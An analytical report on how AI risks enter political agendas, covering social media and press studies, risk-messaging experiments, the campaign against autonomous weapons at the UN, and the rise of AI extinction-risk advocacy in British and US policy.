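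Schiff used the fitted equations to estimate the effects of a sudden jump in posts about AI. A jump in public posts was followed by more posts from Congress in the following weeks, but a jump in congressional posts had no clear effect on the public. Public attention explained about 9 to 10 per cent of the variation in congressional attention.

A simpler model compared posts within the same week. The table shows how congressional posting changed when public posting rose by one standard deviation, a typical swing from its average. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if the two kinds of posting were unrelated.

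| Subject of the posts | Extra congressional posts per week | Increase over the usual level | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in general | 1.49 | 22.4% | 0.003 |
| Innovation and the economy | 0.46 | 20.2% | 0.015 |
| Ethics | 0.26 | 13.1% | 0.149 |
| International competition | 0.03 | 3.7% | 0.733 |

Schiff concludes that the public influenced Congress on AI in general and on its economic side, but had no special influence on ethics. The data are fairly good evidence of a link for innovation but leave the question open for ethics. The estimates for ethics (13.1 per cent) and innovation (20.2 per cent) are both imprecise, so the gap between them could easily be chance.

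Over the three years, the share of congressional AI posts that mentioned ethics rose from almost nothing to about half. Among the public's posts, it rose only from 5 or 6 per cent to 8 per cent. The people using #AI, many of whom were more interested in business and technology, probably did not persuade members of Congress to discuss bias and human rights.

Experts may have caused the rise. Schiff's (2022) doctoral dissertation, *Setting the Agenda for AI*, which also examined federal policy documents, concluded that the US agenda "remains primarily expert-driven". But the Twitter analysis did not separately measure what experts were saying, so it cannot rule out that a scandal over facial recognition or a campaign by a civil rights group caused the rise instead.

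The public may also appear to lead Congress because it reacts faster to the same events. If a company releases a striking product, enthusiasts post about it within the hour, while a congressional office may take days to approve a statement. Schiff warns that the models leave out such events and that the results give only limited support to causal claims.

In an analysis of more than 122 million Twitter messages about politics in general, from 2018 and 2021, US state legislators consistently took up subjects that members of Congress were debating, and they also responded to the public in their own states. An AI risk that gains one prominent supporter in Congress may therefore spread to state legislatures without further help from scientists.

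### Opinion pages and news pages

In the same-week model, a rise in *New York Times* coverage was associated with 13.1 per cent more congressional posts about AI, so it matters who gets into the newspapers. For *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) searched the opinion sections of leading Swedish newspapers from January 2000 to October 2023. Of the 318 articles that mentioned AI, they judged 74 to be really about it. Three researchers read these and classified the central argument of each as concerning a long-term risk (hypothetical or existential), a short-term risk (a concrete, present problem) or no risk.

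| Authors | Long-term risk | Short-term risk | No risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academics | 8 | 14 | 9 | 31 |
| Industry | 1 | 6 | 9 | 15 |
| Academics with industry | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Politicians | 0 | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| Non-governmental organisations | 0 | 5 | 4 | 10 |

In four of the five rows, the published counts do not add up to the published total. The counts add up to 16 for industry, six for academics with industry, 12 for politicians and nine for non-governmental organisations. Academics rank first by both the summed counts and the published totals.

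In Sweden, academics wrote more than twice as many articles as politicians did, including eight of the 11 on long-term risk. Most of the politicians' articles made no argument about risk. One mathematician wrote four of the 11 articles on long-term risk, and no computer scientist wrote any. The academics who raised extinction were therefore mostly not those who work most closely with the technology. Editors may have considered a professorship enough of a qualification, or computer scientists may not have wanted to make the argument.

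Bruinsma and colleagues take the figures as evidence that an academic elite was steering the debate. The figures cover who got published, but not whom editors rejected or whether officials responded. Politicians can also speak in parliament, so they need opinion pages less. Bruinsma and colleagues describe the Swedish parliament as relatively silent on AI while the European Union wrote the law, which suggests that academics could dominate the press debate without changing the official national agenda.

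French coverage looked different. Researchers in France tested whether large technology companies and the government had put AI on the media agenda by analysing 13,795 articles from nine national newspapers, about 3.6 million posts on X and 63,213 on Facebook, all from 2012 to 2022. They used software to group passages whose words tended to occur together and to identify the people and organisations named most often in the articles.

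Those names formed four main clusters in newspapers from 2016 to 2019: technology companies, French and European politicians, carmakers, and defence and aerospace firms. A much smaller cluster contained a left-wing newspaper, a trade union, the Communist Party and the national ethics committee. Coverage rose significantly in 2018, when President Emmanuel Macron announced a national AI strategy. The researchers concluded that companies and the government had set the topic. The timing fits, but they did not test statistically which came first. Newspapers also report a president's plans regardless of his credibility on AI.

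Risks reached the French press by other routes. Articles about the dangers of AI became prominent in 2015, after an open letter on autonomous weapons, helped by the fame of signatories such as the physicist Stephen Hawking. From 2019, a trial of facial recognition at the Nice carnival helped less famous critics, local politicians and civil liberties groups, get their concerns into the press. Left-leaning newspapers then wrote more about surveillance and freedoms, and right-leaning ones more about innovation and the economy.

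The Swedish and French results are compatible, because opinion pages publish arguments that people submit, whereas news pages largely follow what powerful people do.

### Which warnings move the public

Campaigners who lack access to officials or editors may try to win over the public first. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 short messages on 1,063 people in the United States to see which would make them most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

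Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the person picked the most and least compelling. This method, called maximum difference scaling, stops people from rating every message highly. A message scores above zero if people pick it as most compelling more often than as least compelling.

Jobs scored highest, followed by children, and existential risk came last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, although people aged 18 to 24 placed it fourth. The messages about children scored most consistently, which suggests that the theme's success did not depend on the wording of one message. A single unpopular message lowered the average for mental health.

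The authors work for the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, which campaign or advise on public issues. They want the public to demand regulation, and they had already argued for talking about everyday harms. But they also regard extinction as a serious risk, so they had no evident reason to want that theme to fail.

A forced ranking also has to put something last, so the result shows that people found existential risk less compelling than jobs, but not that it had no effect on them. In a separate study of 1,200 Americans, messages about existential and catastrophic risk raised both perceived risk and support for regulation compared with a control. Fearful messages raised perceived risk the most, while hopeful ones raised support for regulation the most.

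People who choose to hear the case for AI existential risk at length can change their minds considerably. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed people at a Harvard University book talk. Their median estimate of existential risk from AI, if its development continued unimpeded, rose from 50 to 70 per cent. Those who knew least about the subject tended to shift most. But an audience with a median estimate of 50 per cent before the talk is not typical, and the survey had no comparison group that heard a different talk. Everyone surveyed also attended the same Harvard event, so there is no way to tell whether the university's name contributed to the shift.

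Even a compelling message may not lead to political action. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw their own employment as a political matter, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. They also found that online searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low despite prominent public warnings, and that searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported suicides linked to chatbots. The famous people who signed the warnings could still have reached officials directly, which search data would not show.

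### Changing the messenger

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have sent officials the same warning about AI from different sources. None appears to have done this with the public for warnings about extinction, misuse or concentrated power.

In one online experiment, participants read positive or negative accounts of AI's environmental impact from either a scientist or a journalist. Negative accounts increased support for regulation and positive ones reduced it, but the choice of messenger had little effect. This is evidence against the view that credibility strongly influences the public, but the test is narrow because the gap in standing between a scientist and a journalist may be much smaller than the gap between a Nobel laureate and an unknown campaigner.

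*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) used a similar design to test messages about US policy proposals. Some participants were told that a message came from a policy expert, others were told it came from an expert AI model, and the rest were told nothing about its source. The AI label did not make the message less persuasive.

Both experiments may miss the stage at which credibility matters most, when people choose what to read. Survey participants read whatever the researchers give them. A minister's office receives far more than its staff can read, and they may choose which letters to open by how well known the sender is. Credibility could therefore strongly affect whether a text gets read, even if it does little to make the text more persuasive.

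Other studies change the messenger and the message together. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) gave each AI expert one of four passages at random. One was by Stuart Russell, who wrote a leading AI textbook, and another was a vivid scenario of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner. If Russell's readers responded differently, the cause could be his reputation or his argument.

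Focus groups in August 2026 offer tentative evidence that events can persuade people more than famous names do. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) describes how the consultancy replaced a script's references to technology executives Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei with an account of a real incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The change had "a sizable persuasive effect", and risks that had seemed like conjecture became believable. However, the two versions went to different rounds of groups, so differences between participants may explain part of the effect. Executives who sell AI may also be unusually unpersuasive when they warn about it.

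*Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) found that US adults viewed AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they doubted AI scientists' prudence. Views of AI scientists were less politicised than views of climate scientists, which is consistent with the survey of state legislators. The study treated AI scientists as one group, but people might see those who warn about the technology as more prudent than those who build it.

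The clearest evidence that lawmakers are influenced by who delivers a message comes from outside AI. Between March 2016 and March 2018, researchers ran four experiments on lobbying in two US state legislatures. A nonpartisan legislative staff member influenced legislators more than a passionate public advocate or professional lobbyists did. The staff member's neutrality may explain this, but staff also work in the same building as legislators and are easy to question, so some of their influence may have come from access.

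## How autonomous weapons reached the UN agenda

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without human intervention. Academics were calling for a ban on such weapons by 2004, but for years the large advocacy organisations took no interest. In 2012 one of the best known, Human Rights Watch, took up the cause, and in 2014 governments began to discuss it at the United Nations (UN). This is the clearest documented case of an established organisation helping to bring an AI risk onto an official agenda. Little-known campaigners had already asked for much the same thing, so the case also allows a comparison that the email and survey experiments did not.

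### From "science fiction" to a campaign

Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, followed the academics' efforts from 2007 and described them in her book *"Lost" Causes* (2014). She posted the book's opening on the blog Duck of Minerva. In 2009, many leading figures in disarmament groups found the idea of a ban bemusing. They pointed out that people in war zones faced far more serious threats, and that nobody had yet built or used the weapons. "You don't need a norm for science fiction," one of them said. As late as spring 2011, no non-governmental organisation (NGO) had formally put autonomous weapons on its agenda.

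Accounts differ on when the International Committee for Robot Arms Control began warning about autonomous weapons. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen (2019), in *‘Targeting Lethal Weapons’*, report that the roboticist Noel Sharkey and three other academics founded the committee in 2009. Carpenter's World Politics Review article, *The Politics of Advocacy*, dates the committee's warnings to 2004, five years before it existed. Individual scholars had spoken out before the committee was founded, including Sharkey from 2007. The large organisations therefore passed over the idea for about eight years, but they had been passing over the committee for only about three of those years.

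In September 2011, Jakob Kellenberger, then president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), discussed autonomous weapons in a speech on new technology and the laws of war. The next month, the subject appeared in an internal planning memo at Human Rights Watch. On 5 March 2012, Article 36, a small British NGO, became the first to call publicly for a ban. Representatives of seven NGOs, including Human Rights Watch and Article 36, met in New York on 17 November and agreed to form a coalition. Two days later, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic published *Losing Humanity*, which called for a ban. Human Rights Watch (2014) describes it as the first major civil society report on the topic.

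Carpenter counts nine well-known organisations that joined the steering committee within a month. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen list eight members when the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launched in London in April 2013. Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, who coordinated the campaign, dates the first meeting to October 2012 (in *Passing the Baton*). Whichever month is right, the founders met before the report came out, so its publication cannot have convinced them, although some may have read drafts.

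### Why small groups need a gatekeeper

Carpenter calls the selection of issues by powerful organisations "agenda vetting". It begins with people who see a problem and want others to act on it. Sharkey, for example, knew a great deal about robots but had never worked in advocacy. Such people need an organisation that already has access to policymakers. On weapons, Carpenter considers Human Rights Watch and the ICRC the most important of these gatekeepers. They receive more proposals than they can take on. Other groups tend to join when they adopt a proposal, but one they decline seldom gets far, however persistent its supporters.

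To find out how organisations choose which issues to take up, Carpenter and three colleagues ran focus groups with people who work on human security. Participants mentioned who was promoting an issue, what kind of organisation was considering it, the political situation, the nature of the issue, and relations among the organisations in the network. When judging specific proposals, they most consistently mentioned the nature of the issue and relations within the network.

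Human Rights Watch takes up an issue only if it fits the organisation's mandate, which requires it to argue from human rights and humanitarian law. Success also has to look possible. In the early 2000s, its officials were wary of seeking a ban on small arms transfers because American gun lobby groups strongly opposed one. The organisation also considers potential allies, since a campaign is cheaper to run with partners who have worked together before. Finally, it has to protect its reputation, because diplomats who trust it on landmines might take it less seriously if it campaigned against robots that did not exist. Wareham recalls that media pundits did immediately deride the campaign's name and call its goal unrealistic.

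Other groups have reasons to follow a gatekeeper. On the day *Losing Humanity* came out, Carpenter wrote on Duck of Minerva that a full report means more than a press release because it shows that an organisation has committed thought and resources. A small group can take such a report as a sign that the issue is serious and that somebody else will do much of the work. It may also want to join early, while the campaign's demands are still open to discussion.

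Carpenter argues that much of a gatekeeper's power comes from its position among other organisations. Two measures from network analysis describe this position more precisely. In-degree centrality is the number of organisations that link to a given one, for example from their websites. Betweenness centrality measures how often an organisation lies on the shortest path between two others. Suppose ten weapons groups all deal with Human Rights Watch but not with one another. Its in-degree is ten, and all 45 pairs of groups depend on it to put them in touch. If Human Rights Watch ignores an issue, the groups cannot easily discover that several of them care about it.

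An organisation with many links to other groups could set the agenda even if nobody thought it especially expert. Carpenter attributed Human Rights Watch's influence to its "credibility and centrality", but the two are hard to separate. Groups may link to it because they trust it, and its many links give officials another reason to trust it.

Adoption also changed the issue. Earlier critics had argued that robots would make wars more likely, or that people have a right not to die by a machine's decision. *Losing Humanity* focused on the danger to civilians, which Carpenter thought was most likely to interest militaries and humanitarian lawyers. It also distinguished fully autonomous weapons from drones that a person controls.

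Before Human Rights Watch acted on autonomous weapons, *Vetting the Advocacy Agenda* (Carpenter 2011) used them as an example of a neglected issue and argued that the choices of highly connected organisations help explain such neglect. When *Losing Humanity* appeared, Carpenter predicted that the issue would move to the centre of the disarmament agenda. It did, which counts in the theory's favour, but the prediction was fairly safe because seven groups had agreed to campaign together two days earlier.

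### Weapons that drew no comparable campaign

Autonomous weapons would have been an odd choice for an NGO campaign if suffering or public concern determined which weapons NGOs campaigned against. Carpenter compares them with depleted uranium and armed drones. Depleted uranium is a dense metal left over from uranium enrichment, which armies use in armour-piercing ammunition. Armed drones are flown remotely by a person who decides when to fire.

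| | Autonomous weapons | Depleted uranium | Remotely piloted drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known victims | None when the campaign began | Possible harm to people near contaminated sites | People killed or injured in strikes |
| Human Rights Watch's role | Led the campaign | Had not made the issue a priority by 2014 | Worked on the issue, as did Amnesty International |
| Shared demand | A ban | A ban, later joined by calls for openness and clean-up | None |

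In a 2014 post on Duck of Minerva, Carpenter notes that groups had lobbied against depleted uranium since 2003. These groups had closer ties to the nuclear and environmental movements than to mainstream humanitarian disarmament groups, and their issue involved health, the environment and arms control. In her research, issues that span several fields often have the hardest time finding an organization to take them up.

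Human Rights Watch may have held back because the evidence was uncertain, which is a simpler explanation than the campaigners' connections. Few large studies had measured the health effects, and Doug Weir, who coordinated the campaign, said the main question was how far civilians had been exposed. The case against autonomous weapons had no medical evidence either, but it did not need any because it rested on the legal argument that a machine could not reliably tell civilians from combatants.

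Campaigners can reach a UN agenda without the support of leading gatekeepers such as Human Rights Watch and the ICRC, as the campaign against depleted uranium weapons did. The General Assembly began adopting resolutions on these weapons in 2007, seven years before the first UN talks on autonomous weapons. The lack of gatekeeper support may, however, have made a treaty less likely.

Drones present the opposite problem for the theory, because the gatekeepers did take up the issue. *Targeting Drones* (Nylen, 2021), a dissertation that Carpenter supervised, drew on 38 interviews and 300 advocacy documents. Some activists wanted to ban armed drones, while others wanted governments to use them lawfully. After an American drone killed the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani in January 2020, some groups wanted to call the strike illegal, but Human Rights Watch and Amnesty hesitated. More than a month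 later, the activists still had no joint statement.

Nylen argues that less powerful groups, including some in Pakistan, can also withhold approval. By refusing to work with a large organisation, they deny legitimacy to how it describes the problem. Nylen calls this "inverse vetting". This suggests that a gatekeeper's support is not enough when the people most affected want something else. Autonomous weapons had not yet harmed anyone, so the campaign had no victims' groups that could object to its terms.

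### Whether Human Rights Watch led or followed

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen point out that Kellenberger's speech, which Carpenter treats as a turning point, was hardly a call to action. Kellenberger said nobody had yet weaponised the systems and asked the audience to consider whether the technology might reduce civilian casualties. By Wareham's account, the planning memo at Human Rights Watch then circulated for about a year "with no particular urgency". Work began in earnest soon after Article 36 called for a ban. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen infer that Human Rights Watch acted because it feared losing control of the issue to competitors.

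Gatekeepers have followed others before. Six NGOs founded the campaign against landmines in October 1992, and the ICRC endorsed a ban only in February 1994. Still, Article 36 did not create a large coalition by itself. In May 2012, more than two months after the group's call, Carpenter observed that a strong network on autonomous weapons had yet to emerge (*Networks in Arms*, Duck of Minerva, 2012). The two accounts are compatible if Article 36 affected when Human Rights Watch acted, and Human Rights Watch affected how many others joined.

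Organizers also did much of their recruiting among groups they already knew. Of the eight groups on the steering committee at the launch, seven had worked closely on the landmine campaign or had leaders who had. Several had never worked on autonomous weapons. Wareham told Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen that Human Rights Watch first approached NGOs it knew from the campaign against cluster munitions, bombs that scatter many smaller ones, and only later invited Sharkey, one of the specialists who had raised the alarm.

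That earlier campaign also helps explain the timing. The treaty banning cluster munitions came into force in August 2010, which gave experienced campaigners more time for other work. Wareham recalled in an interview with the writers' group Collective 20 that autonomous weapons had been on a list of concerns for years, but "we didn't have the resources or the time" until 2011. On this account, staff shortages delayed the campaign more than doubts about the academics' credibility did. The remark about science fiction suggests that at least some organisations also had such doubts.

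Free staff time better explains when a new campaign could start than why it targeted autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch could have campaigned against depleted uranium instead. The field was not idle either, because many of the same people were joining campaigns against nuclear weapons and the use of explosives in towns.

News coverage of drone warfare may also have helped. When a reader of her blog suggested this, Carpenter replied that drones were a separate issue, but that the link people saw between drones and autonomous weapons had made a difference. However, one would expect publicity about drones to help the campaign against drones most, and that campaign never united. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen found no obvious event that triggered the campaign against autonomous weapons.

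Some officials were interested before the campaign began. Wareham writes that the campaigners soon found themselves "pushing on an open door". Government officials and serving military officers asked where the campaign had been, and the campaigners learned of fierce arguments inside the Pentagon about replacing soldiers with machines. This is fairly good evidence that Human Rights Watch did not create official interest from nothing, since a campaigner has little reason to invent a story that makes her own work sound easier.

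The case comes close to the minimum standard for evidence from real campaigns. Human Rights Watch spoke out before the UN talks began, no single scandal or election explains the timing, and less prominent groups with a similar message had made less progress. But Human Rights Watch also had more staff, more experience and better contacts than the academics, so the history is good evidence that its support mattered but only weak evidence that credibility was the decisive part of that support.

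### Talks without a treaty

Governments held their talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular weapons. Its members decide by consensus, so one country can block a proposal that all the others support. Wareham said the United States allowed the talks in this forum "because they thought they could control it". That is a campaigner's view of American motives, but it would explain why the issue got onto the agenda comparatively easily, since a government that can veto any result risks little by agreeing to a discussion.

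Human Rights Watch's standing helped it much less after that. It had to persuade a handful of organisations it already knew to start the campaign, but a treaty in this forum needed the consent of the countries developing the weapons. Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022) criticised the meetings for not producing even voluntary commitments. Over the previous year, India and Russia had repeatedly blocked proposals to begin negotiations, according to *New Report Identifies More Effective Routes to Protecting Civilians, Avoiding Insecurity* (2022), the Harvard clinic's announcement of the same study. Both countries had also tried to keep NGOs out of the discussions.

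The study recommended moving to a forum that takes votes. Governments had negotiated the landmine and cluster munitions treaties outside the UN, where no objector could stop them. Canada sponsored the landmine campaign and Norway sponsored the cluster munitions campaign, but the campaign against autonomous weapons had no comparable sponsor in its early years. By November 2018, 28 countries supported a ban, and 26 of them had ties to the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mainly developing countries. A treaty without the leading military powers might still stigmatise the weapons, but it would not bind the countries most likely to build them.

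Support was easier to win in the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto. In October 2022, 70 countries issued a joint statement there on the "serious concerns" that autonomous weapons raise. Human Rights Watch's *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* notes that the United States signed it while continuing to oppose treaty negotiations. In December 2023 the Assembly adopted its first resolution on the subject, by 152 votes to four with 11 abstentions. A second followed a year later, by 166 votes to three with 15 abstentions. These resolutions kept the issue on the agenda but do not oblige any state to give up a weapon.

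CCW members met again in Geneva in November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding agreement. The campaign headlined its own tally *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) describes the 98 more cautiously, as states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Russia argued that existing law already covered the weapons. The United States preferred non-binding rules to immediate treaty prohibitions.

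On 21 November the 128 parties agreed to spend two years developing an "international instrument", without deciding whether it would be legally binding. The conference president, Julien Thöni, told reporters that the text says "elaborate" because some countries objected to "negotiate" (AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026)). Thöni's own government, Switzerland's, called the result a significant step forward, while Human Rights Watch called it disappointing.

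The campaign's choice of argument may have contributed to the delay. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen contend that the humanitarian argument for a ban suited the skills of Human Rights Watch and its partners better than the politics. Many of the countries that supported a ban were more worried about falling further behind richer militaries. In 2012 a reader of Carpenter's blog predicted that the focus on civilians would lead to endless debates about what machines can do, and to cautious deployment instead of a global convention. The prediction has been right so far, although the consensus rule would have hindered any other argument too.

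A group of government experts will draft the text in 2027 and 2028 and recommend whether it should be binding. Any of the 128 parties will still be able to reject it.

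## How extinction risk reached governments, and how its advocates' standing was challenged

The academics who opposed autonomous weapons needed Human Rights Watch because they lacked their own access to government. People who feared that AI could kill everyone also lacked access, and their case was harder to make because officials can picture an armed robot more easily than human extinction caused by AI. They built their own institutions, found rich donors and, in 2023, gained the public support of famous scientists and the heads of leading AI companies.

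### Building a community of experts

Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, recount that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000 to speed up the development of AI that could outdo people at any mental task. By 2005 its staff had come to think that such a system might wipe out humanity, and MIRI became one of the first organisations to work on preventing this. At Oxford, the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute to study this and other threats to human survival. His book *Superintelligence*, which drew on more than a decade of discussions with MIRI's members, made the risk much better known.

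Oxford gave the idea some prestige, although most people at the two institutes had no background in technical AI research. But they started early and wrote most of the first influential articles, so later researchers and officials adopted their vocabulary. "Alignment", for example, is now a standard term in AI companies and in policy for getting an AI system to pursue the goals that people intend.

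Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, who presented their research at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, describe the people drawn to these ideas as an epistemic community. They studied four of its activities: online forums and careers advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. A student might discover the subject on a forum, get advice on where to work, and end up at an AI company or in a government office. Forecasters turned a vague fear into dates and probabilities that a minister could quote. Research papers made the subject look like a technical field, and prizes paid outsiders to work on it.

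Ahmed and colleagues argue that the community keeps its influence because its members are spread across companies, universities and policy organisations. This spread can make their agreement look more independent than it is. An official may hear the same warning from a professor, a think tank analyst and a company researcher without knowing that all three learned it on the same forum.

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that researchers who built the AI safety field outside academia escaped some of academia's problems but perhaps lost some of its strengths. Forum readers may comment on a paper within hours, but they tend to share the author's assumptions, while a journal is more likely to send the paper to someone who doesn't.

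Much of the money came from people associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade urging elite institutions to take existential risk seriously. The largest donors were Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, through Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. The money funded university centres, think tanks and fellowships that placed people in government offices. Campos and Schiff contrast this "elite-led project" with mass movements such as those on climate change and animal welfare.

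### Two open letters

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, published an open letter that asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that called for governments and others to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

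The May statement asked for no particular policy, which made it easy for people who disagreed about policy to sign. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award for their work on deep learning, the method behind modern AI. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed.

The statement was a single sentence and gave no evidence, so any effect it had on officials must have come largely from who signed it. That makes it an unusually good case for studying credibility. But some signatories also ran companies that governments wanted to attract, so officials could hardly ignore them, even if they doubted the warning. The number of signatures also made news.

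The scientists gave their support partly because the technology had advanced. Bengio has written that he spent years playing down colleagues' warnings and changed his mind after seeing from ChatGPT how far the field had come. Cheung (2024), in *Regulating Generative AI Threats and Social Commons in the Public Interest*, notes that the new models surprised even some experts. ChatGPT therefore alarmed officials directly and also gave them more credible people to listen to, though the two effects can't be fully separated.

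### Britain changes its mind

The United Kingdom changed its position quickly enough for the order of events to be informative.

| 2023 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 22 March | The Future of Life Institute publishes its letter |
| 29 March | A government white paper describes existential risk as high in impact but low in probability |
| April | The government announces a £100 million taskforce, mainly to build up British AI capability. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, warns in the *Financial Times* about a race to "God-like AI" |
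| 24 May | The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, meets the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
| 30 May | The Center for AI Safety publishes its statement |
| June | Sunak announces a summit on AI safety, and Hogarth becomes chair of the taskforce |
| September | The government renames it the Frontier AI Taskforce |

Cheung (2025), in *Generative AI, generating crisis*, argues that the UK changed its approach in response to a perceived crisis and the framing of AI as a threat to humanity. ChatGPT and its successors helped to create the sense of crisis. But the white paper came out four months after ChatGPT, so ChatGPT's release did not immediately change the official view of extinction risk. White papers take months to write, though, and this one may have reflected earlier views. A crisis also better explains why ministers wanted a new policy than why they chose this one.

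The scientists' statement appeared shortly before the summit announcement. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023) links the two, describing policymakers as in "a state of panic" when Sunak announced the summit. Sunak responded to the statement by saying the government was looking at the issue very carefully. That month, Hogarth cited the statement when asking AI specialists to join the taskforce.

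Yet by the government's own account, the company heads had already discussed existential threats with Sunak at the meeting on 24 May. The statement came six days later, so it cannot have introduced Downing Street to the idea, although it may have made the idea safer to act on. Because the same three company heads then signed the statement, it is impossible to tell from the dates alone whether Sunak was responding to scientists or to companies.

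Advisers' influence is clearest in what the government did next. The taskforce emphasized safety much more after Hogarth arrived. In July the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank that works on extreme risks, presented Sunak's special advisers with a paper on regulating the most advanced models, which included a proposal to license them. Sunak had already announced the summit by then, so the presentation could have affected what the government discussed there but not the decision to hold it.

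People close to the effort claimed little credit for the original change. Matt Clifford, an adviser to the taskforce, told an effective altruism conference in June 2023 that most people in policy did not know the arguments about AI safety, and that talk of apocalypse did not usually persuade them. Haydn Belfield of Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk said that similar groups had petitioned the government for years and were probably no better at it than before, but that the world had got worse. Lobbyists usually have reason to exaggerate their success, so this modesty is fairly good evidence that events mattered more than their skill. The government also disputed claims that effective altruism was shaping its policy.

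The British case therefore meets only part of the minimum standard for showing that credibility mattered. Eminent people spoke before the government acted, and less eminent people such as Yudkowsky had made much the same case for years with less success. But the arrival of much better AI could also explain the timing, since Yudkowsky had no system like GPT-4 to point to in 2005.

### Grants and government fellowships

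Critics attacked the advocates' independence as their influence grew. David Sacks, the former White House AI and crypto adviser, has blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for Americans' negative views of AI. Fortune (2025) reported that the complaint focused on funding from Open Philanthropy. A spokesperson for the organisation replied that AI has enormous potential but poses "some unprecedented risks", and that leaders across the political spectrum agree. The reply defends the organisation's motives but does not address how much of the apparent agreement resulted from its funding.

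Three of four partners that Britain's taskforce announced in 2023 had funding from donors linked to effective altruism. One was the Center for AI Safety, which had received $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy. Officials should be wary of counting the views of several organisations with the same funder as independent opinions. Such grants do not make a warning false, though, and donors naturally choose people who already share their concerns.

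In Washington, the dispute has centred on the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that pays the salaries of technology specialists who work temporarily in government. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that Horizon started with $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy. Good Ventures, another organisation run by Moskovitz and his wife, gave it $11.8 million in 2023. Horizon had placed nine fellows with Republicans in Congress, six with Democrats, and others in the White House and the departments of defence and commerce.

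Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said fellows have a conflict of interest when they work on policies that matter to their funder. One fellow worked in the office of Jim Banks, a Republican senator who later introduced a bill to give American customers priority over foreign ones for advanced chips. Many effective altruists support limits on chip exports to China, but so do national security hawks, so Banks had other reasons to introduce the bill. His office did not answer when asked whether the fellow had helped with it.

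Horizon replied that it takes no policy positions, that host offices direct the fellows' work and that it does not select fellows for their ideology. Some fellows have published criticisms of apocalyptic arguments about AI and of burdensome regulation. The mix of parties also counts against a single political project. Still, if staff in Congress are as persuasive as the staff member in the state lobbying experiments, a fellow who believes in a cause may do more for it than its donors could by writing to the senator themselves, even without instructions from those donors. The fellow would need access to have this influence, but not a public reputation.

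Another objection concerns the advocates' legitimacy, and better technical credentials would not answer it. Politico's *DC vs. Silicon Valley* reports that effective altruists' generally white and privileged backgrounds made some people in Washington suspicious, particularly Black lawmakers worried about harm to marginalised communities.

### Whether the famous signatories speak for the field

Hinton and Bengio are among the most eminent AI researchers, but their eminence doesn't show that most researchers share their views on extinction risk. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI threatens humanity's survival. Surveys of less famous researchers seem to support opposite conclusions about which view is typical.

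A team at University College London (UCL) asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries an open question about what worried them most. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, concludes that extinction is not the main worry for most of them. In 2022, by contrast, the research group AI Impacts asked machine learning researchers for probabilities. Nolan (2026) summarises the typical answers in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*.

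| Survey | What researchers had to give | Result |
|---|---|---|
| UCL | Their biggest worry about AI, in their own words | 3.4% of answers mentioned existential risk |
| AI Impacts | The probability that AI advances cause human extinction or a similarly severe outcome | Typical answer: 5% |
| AI Impacts | The probability that this happens because people lose control of advanced AI | Typical answer: 10% |

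The results are compatible, because a person's greatest worry need not be the worst outcome they consider possible. A researcher who thinks that AI is already flooding elections with false videos, and that it has a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone, might reasonably answer "misinformation" to the UCL team and "5 per cent" to AI Impacts. So the 3.4 per cent figure does not mean that the other 96.6 per cent think extinction is impossible, or even very unlikely.

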